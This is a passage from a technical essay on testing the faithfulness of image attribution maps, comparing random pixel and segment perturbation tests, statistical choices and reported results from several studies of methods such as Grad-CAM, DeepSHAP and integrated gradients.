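Removing random groups of scattered pixels takes away nearly the same share of the object and of the background each time. Suppose an object covers 10,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, and each draw removes a random 20% of all the pixels. Each draw then removes about 2,000 of the object's pixels, and in 95% of draws the number is between roughly 1,930 and 2,070. Any differences in the class score come from small chance differences in the positions of the removed pixels and from the classifier's response to the particular speckled pattern, which the attribution map is not meant to predict. Random groups of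 segments vary more, because one draw can remove a dog's head and the next only sky.

If effects add exactly, this similarity does no harm, because the predicted and observed changes shrink together. Segments can still raise the correlation by averaging away noise. Suppose each pixel's attribution score is the sum of a regional part, shared by its whole segment, and a part of its own. The single-pixel effect has the same regional part and an unrelated part of its own. If the regional part has variance *s*² and each individual part has variance *t*², the correlation across pixels is *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²). For segments of *m* pixels it is

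$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2/m}.$$

Gevaert and colleagues aimed for about 100 segments per image in IROF, the segment version of deletion. Each segment then holds about 10 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image or about 500 of an ImageNet image. A pixel correlation of 0.05 would become 0.34 for the CIFAR-10 segments and 0.96 for the ImageNet segments. This would explain why segments helped most on the largest images, although nobody has checked whether real maps and effects follow this simple pattern.

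### What the segment test gives up

Averaging also removes every real difference between pixels in the same segment, so this test, like IROF, cannot give a map a higher score for pinpointing a small mark inside a large segment. Shuffling the scores within each segment would leave a map's Seg-Sensitivity-*n* unchanged. The higher signal-to-noise ratio therefore applies to a test of how well a map scores whole segments, not individual pixels.

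The test averages the scores in each segment instead of summing them, so the correlation can be below 1 even if pixel effects add up and the attribution map gives them exactly.

Gevaert and colleagues found that, on the larger images, two groups of methods did well on different tests. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which produce coarse maps, did better on some, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients, which produce fine-grained maps from modified gradients, did better on others. These results don't clearly support the expectation that a segment test would favour coarse maps, which lose little when averaged over regions. DeepLIFT scores inputs by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image, and Expected Gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines taken from the training data.

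Coarse maps had their clearest advantage on Impact Coverage. In this test, the evaluator pastes an adversarial patch into the picture, which makes the classifier give a wrong answer, and measures how well the map's top pixels overlap with the patch. This advantage is hard to interpret because a few pixels of the patch may have been enough to cause the wrong answer, and a fine map that marked just those pixels would get a low score.

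In the preprint's comparison of DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM on ImageNet, Grad-CAM does better on most tests but clearly worse on two, IROF and the number of top pixels the evaluator must remove before the predicted class changes. IROF tests segments, yet the fine-grained DeepSHAP beat the coarser Grad-CAM on it, so working with segments does not by itself favour coarse maps. However, IROF uses only the order of the segments, while Seg-Sensitivity-*n* also uses the sizes of their scores.

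The journal version suggests that fine and coarse maps may need fundamentally different tests, one for single pixels and one for larger areas, and calls for more research on this. Separate tests are sensible for checking a map against its own purpose, but they would not help someone choose between DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM, because scores from different tests have no common scale.

Seg-Sensitivity-*n* also ranked methods more consistently from image to image on the large datasets, as measured by Krippendorff's α. For comparing methods, this is better evidence than the signal-to-noise ratio, which doesn't measure whether a test can separate one method from another. A biased test could also rank methods consistently, though, if its bias were the same from image to image.

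### Choosing tests and comparing methods

Gevaert and colleagues found that results on one dataset often did not hold on another, so they advise developers to run their own comparison. The developer starts with a pilot study, running many tests with several replacement rules on a small number of images (64 in their example). The developer keeps the tests that rank the methods consistently and drops any that closely duplicate another test. On ImageNet, for instance, deletion and IROF were strongly correlated, so Gevaert and colleagues kept only IROF. The developer then runs the remaining tests on more images, with a map of random numbers as a control.

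The journal version adds a check before the main comparison. The developer replaces the network's weights with random numbers, recomputes the maps, and excludes any method whose maps stay too similar to the originals. XRAI passed this check on handwritten digits, as its inventors had reported, but failed it on other datasets.

The preprint recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for deciding whether a method beats the control. The test takes the difference between the two scores on every image, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. Unlike a paired t-test, it does not assume that the differences follow a normal distribution. The journal version uses paired t-tests instead. With 256 images, the choice of test probably has little effect on the conclusion about whether an average advantage is real, unless a few images have extreme scores.

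A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter, so the last step is to count the share of images on which one method beats the other. DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT had very similar average scores, although DeepSHAP takes considerably more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of images in most tests. The two were much closer on CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits DeepLIFT won on most images despite using less computation.

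The share of wins is easy to understand, but noise from random groups pulls it towards 50%, just as noise from sampled pixels does. A method whose true correlation is 0.05 higher on every image could win on only about 64% of images with 100 groups, and on about 87% with 1,000. A share of 64% could therefore mean that the better method varies from image to image, or that one method is always better and the test is too noisy to show it. Repeating the test with new groups on a few images would help distinguish the two.

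### Settings in recent studies

Published results depend on the size and shape of the groups, but papers do not always state them.

| Study | Test | What each draw alters | Draws per image | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gevaert and colleagues | Sensitivity-*n* | *n* scattered inputs, with no value of *n* in the text | 100 | 256 per dataset |
| Gevaert and colleagues | Seg-Sensitivity-*n* | Random segments, again with no stated number | 100 | 256 per dataset |
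| Gevaert and colleagues | Infidelity | The whole image, or a square of unstated size | 1,000 | 256 per dataset |
| Decker and colleagues | Infidelity and faithfulness correlation | 20% of the image, blurred | 200 | 500 |

The missing *n* would be irrelevant only if the pixels' effects were exactly additive. If one laboratory used groups of 10 pixels and another used groups of 10,000, both could report "Sensitivity-*n*" while testing quite different things.

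Decker and colleagues report what share of the image they replace, but their main text describes randomly selected pixels and their appendix describes an image area. The difference matters because blur barely changes scattered pixels but destroys the detail in a solid area, as in deletion tests. Someone trying to reproduce the numbers would need the code.

Their results also show that the choice of score can change which method ranks higher, even when the perturbations stay the same. On a ResNet-18, Grad-CAM had a faithfulness correlation of 0.459 and SmoothGrad 0.444, but SmoothGrad was slightly better on infidelity, at 2.916 against 2.922. The same reversal occurred on Swin, a vision transformer. With 200 draws per image and 500 images, the sampling error in each mean correlation is only about 0.003, provided that every image gets its own draws. The 0.015 gap in correlation is therefore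 probably not due to which areas they happened to blur. It could still depend on which 500 images they used, and the table gives no error bars.

Changing the network had larger effects. EigenCAM, a class-independent method related to Grad-CAM, ranked above integrated gradients on ResNet-18 (0.347 against 0.312) but below it on the vision transformer DeiT (0.058 against 0.122).

They also repeated the ResNet-18 tests with other replacement values. On faithfulness correlation, zeros and the image mean gave the same order for all seven attribution methods, which is encouraging but not surprising if zero was also close to an average colour. On infidelity, integrated gradients came first with zeros (3.14) and guided backpropagation came first with the mean (3.10). DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad also changed places, but the gaps between the methods that swapped were at most 0.07. When zeros replace blur,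 SmoothGrad's faithfulness correlation falls from 0.444 to 0.33, while that of integrated gradients rises from 0.312 to 0.43. Gradient × input, the only other method in both tables, barely changes. If the labels for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were accidentally swapped in one table, correcting them would make all three methods' scores stable. The infidelity scores are also consistent with a swap, since all three would then rise by about 0.24. It would be unwise to cite this reversal as evidence that the choice of replacement affects rankings without checking the original data.

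A map tuned to predict the effects of perturbing random areas may not be the best at finding the pixels whose removal does most damage. Decker and colleagues combined several attribution methods into one map by minimising infidelity on 50 perturbations per image, all using blur. On 200 new perturbations, the combined map had the best infidelity and faithfulness correlation on all five networks. On ResNet-18, it also beat every single method when zeros or the mean replaced blur. But on ROAD, which removes the top-ranked pixels and fills the gaps from their neighbours, it did worse than both guided backpropagation and VarGrad, which scores pixels by how much their gradients vary over noisy copies of the image, when 20% or 30% of the pixels were removed.

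*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) looks for sets of interacting pixels instead of using random groups, and scores each set as a whole. Its main faithfulness test is ROAD. The paper uses 1,000 correctly classified images and reports means and standard deviations over five runs, which is more than the other two studies give for their scores.

The number of runs is useful only if readers know what changed between them. Integrated gradients normally returns the same map each time it is run on the same image, yet the sparsity of its maps has a standard deviation of between 0.05 and 0.11 in the *H-Sets* tables. Random draws in a removal test cannot explain this spread, because measuring sparsity does not involve removing pixels. The spread may come from differences between images.

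Mehrotra and colleagues also varied the size and shape of their sets, although these are part of the attribution method, not the test. Size made little difference to the ranking. On a MobileNet, with limits from 250 to 5,000 features per set, the ROAD score stayed between 0.37 and 0.42, above the best rival's 0.33. Shape mattered more on a ResNet, where *H-Sets* scored 0.26 with regions from Segment Anything, 0.21 with an older segmentation algorithm, and 0.18 with no segmentation. Integrated gradients scored 0.23, so *H-Sets* beat it only with the outlines drawn by Segment Anything, a separate model.
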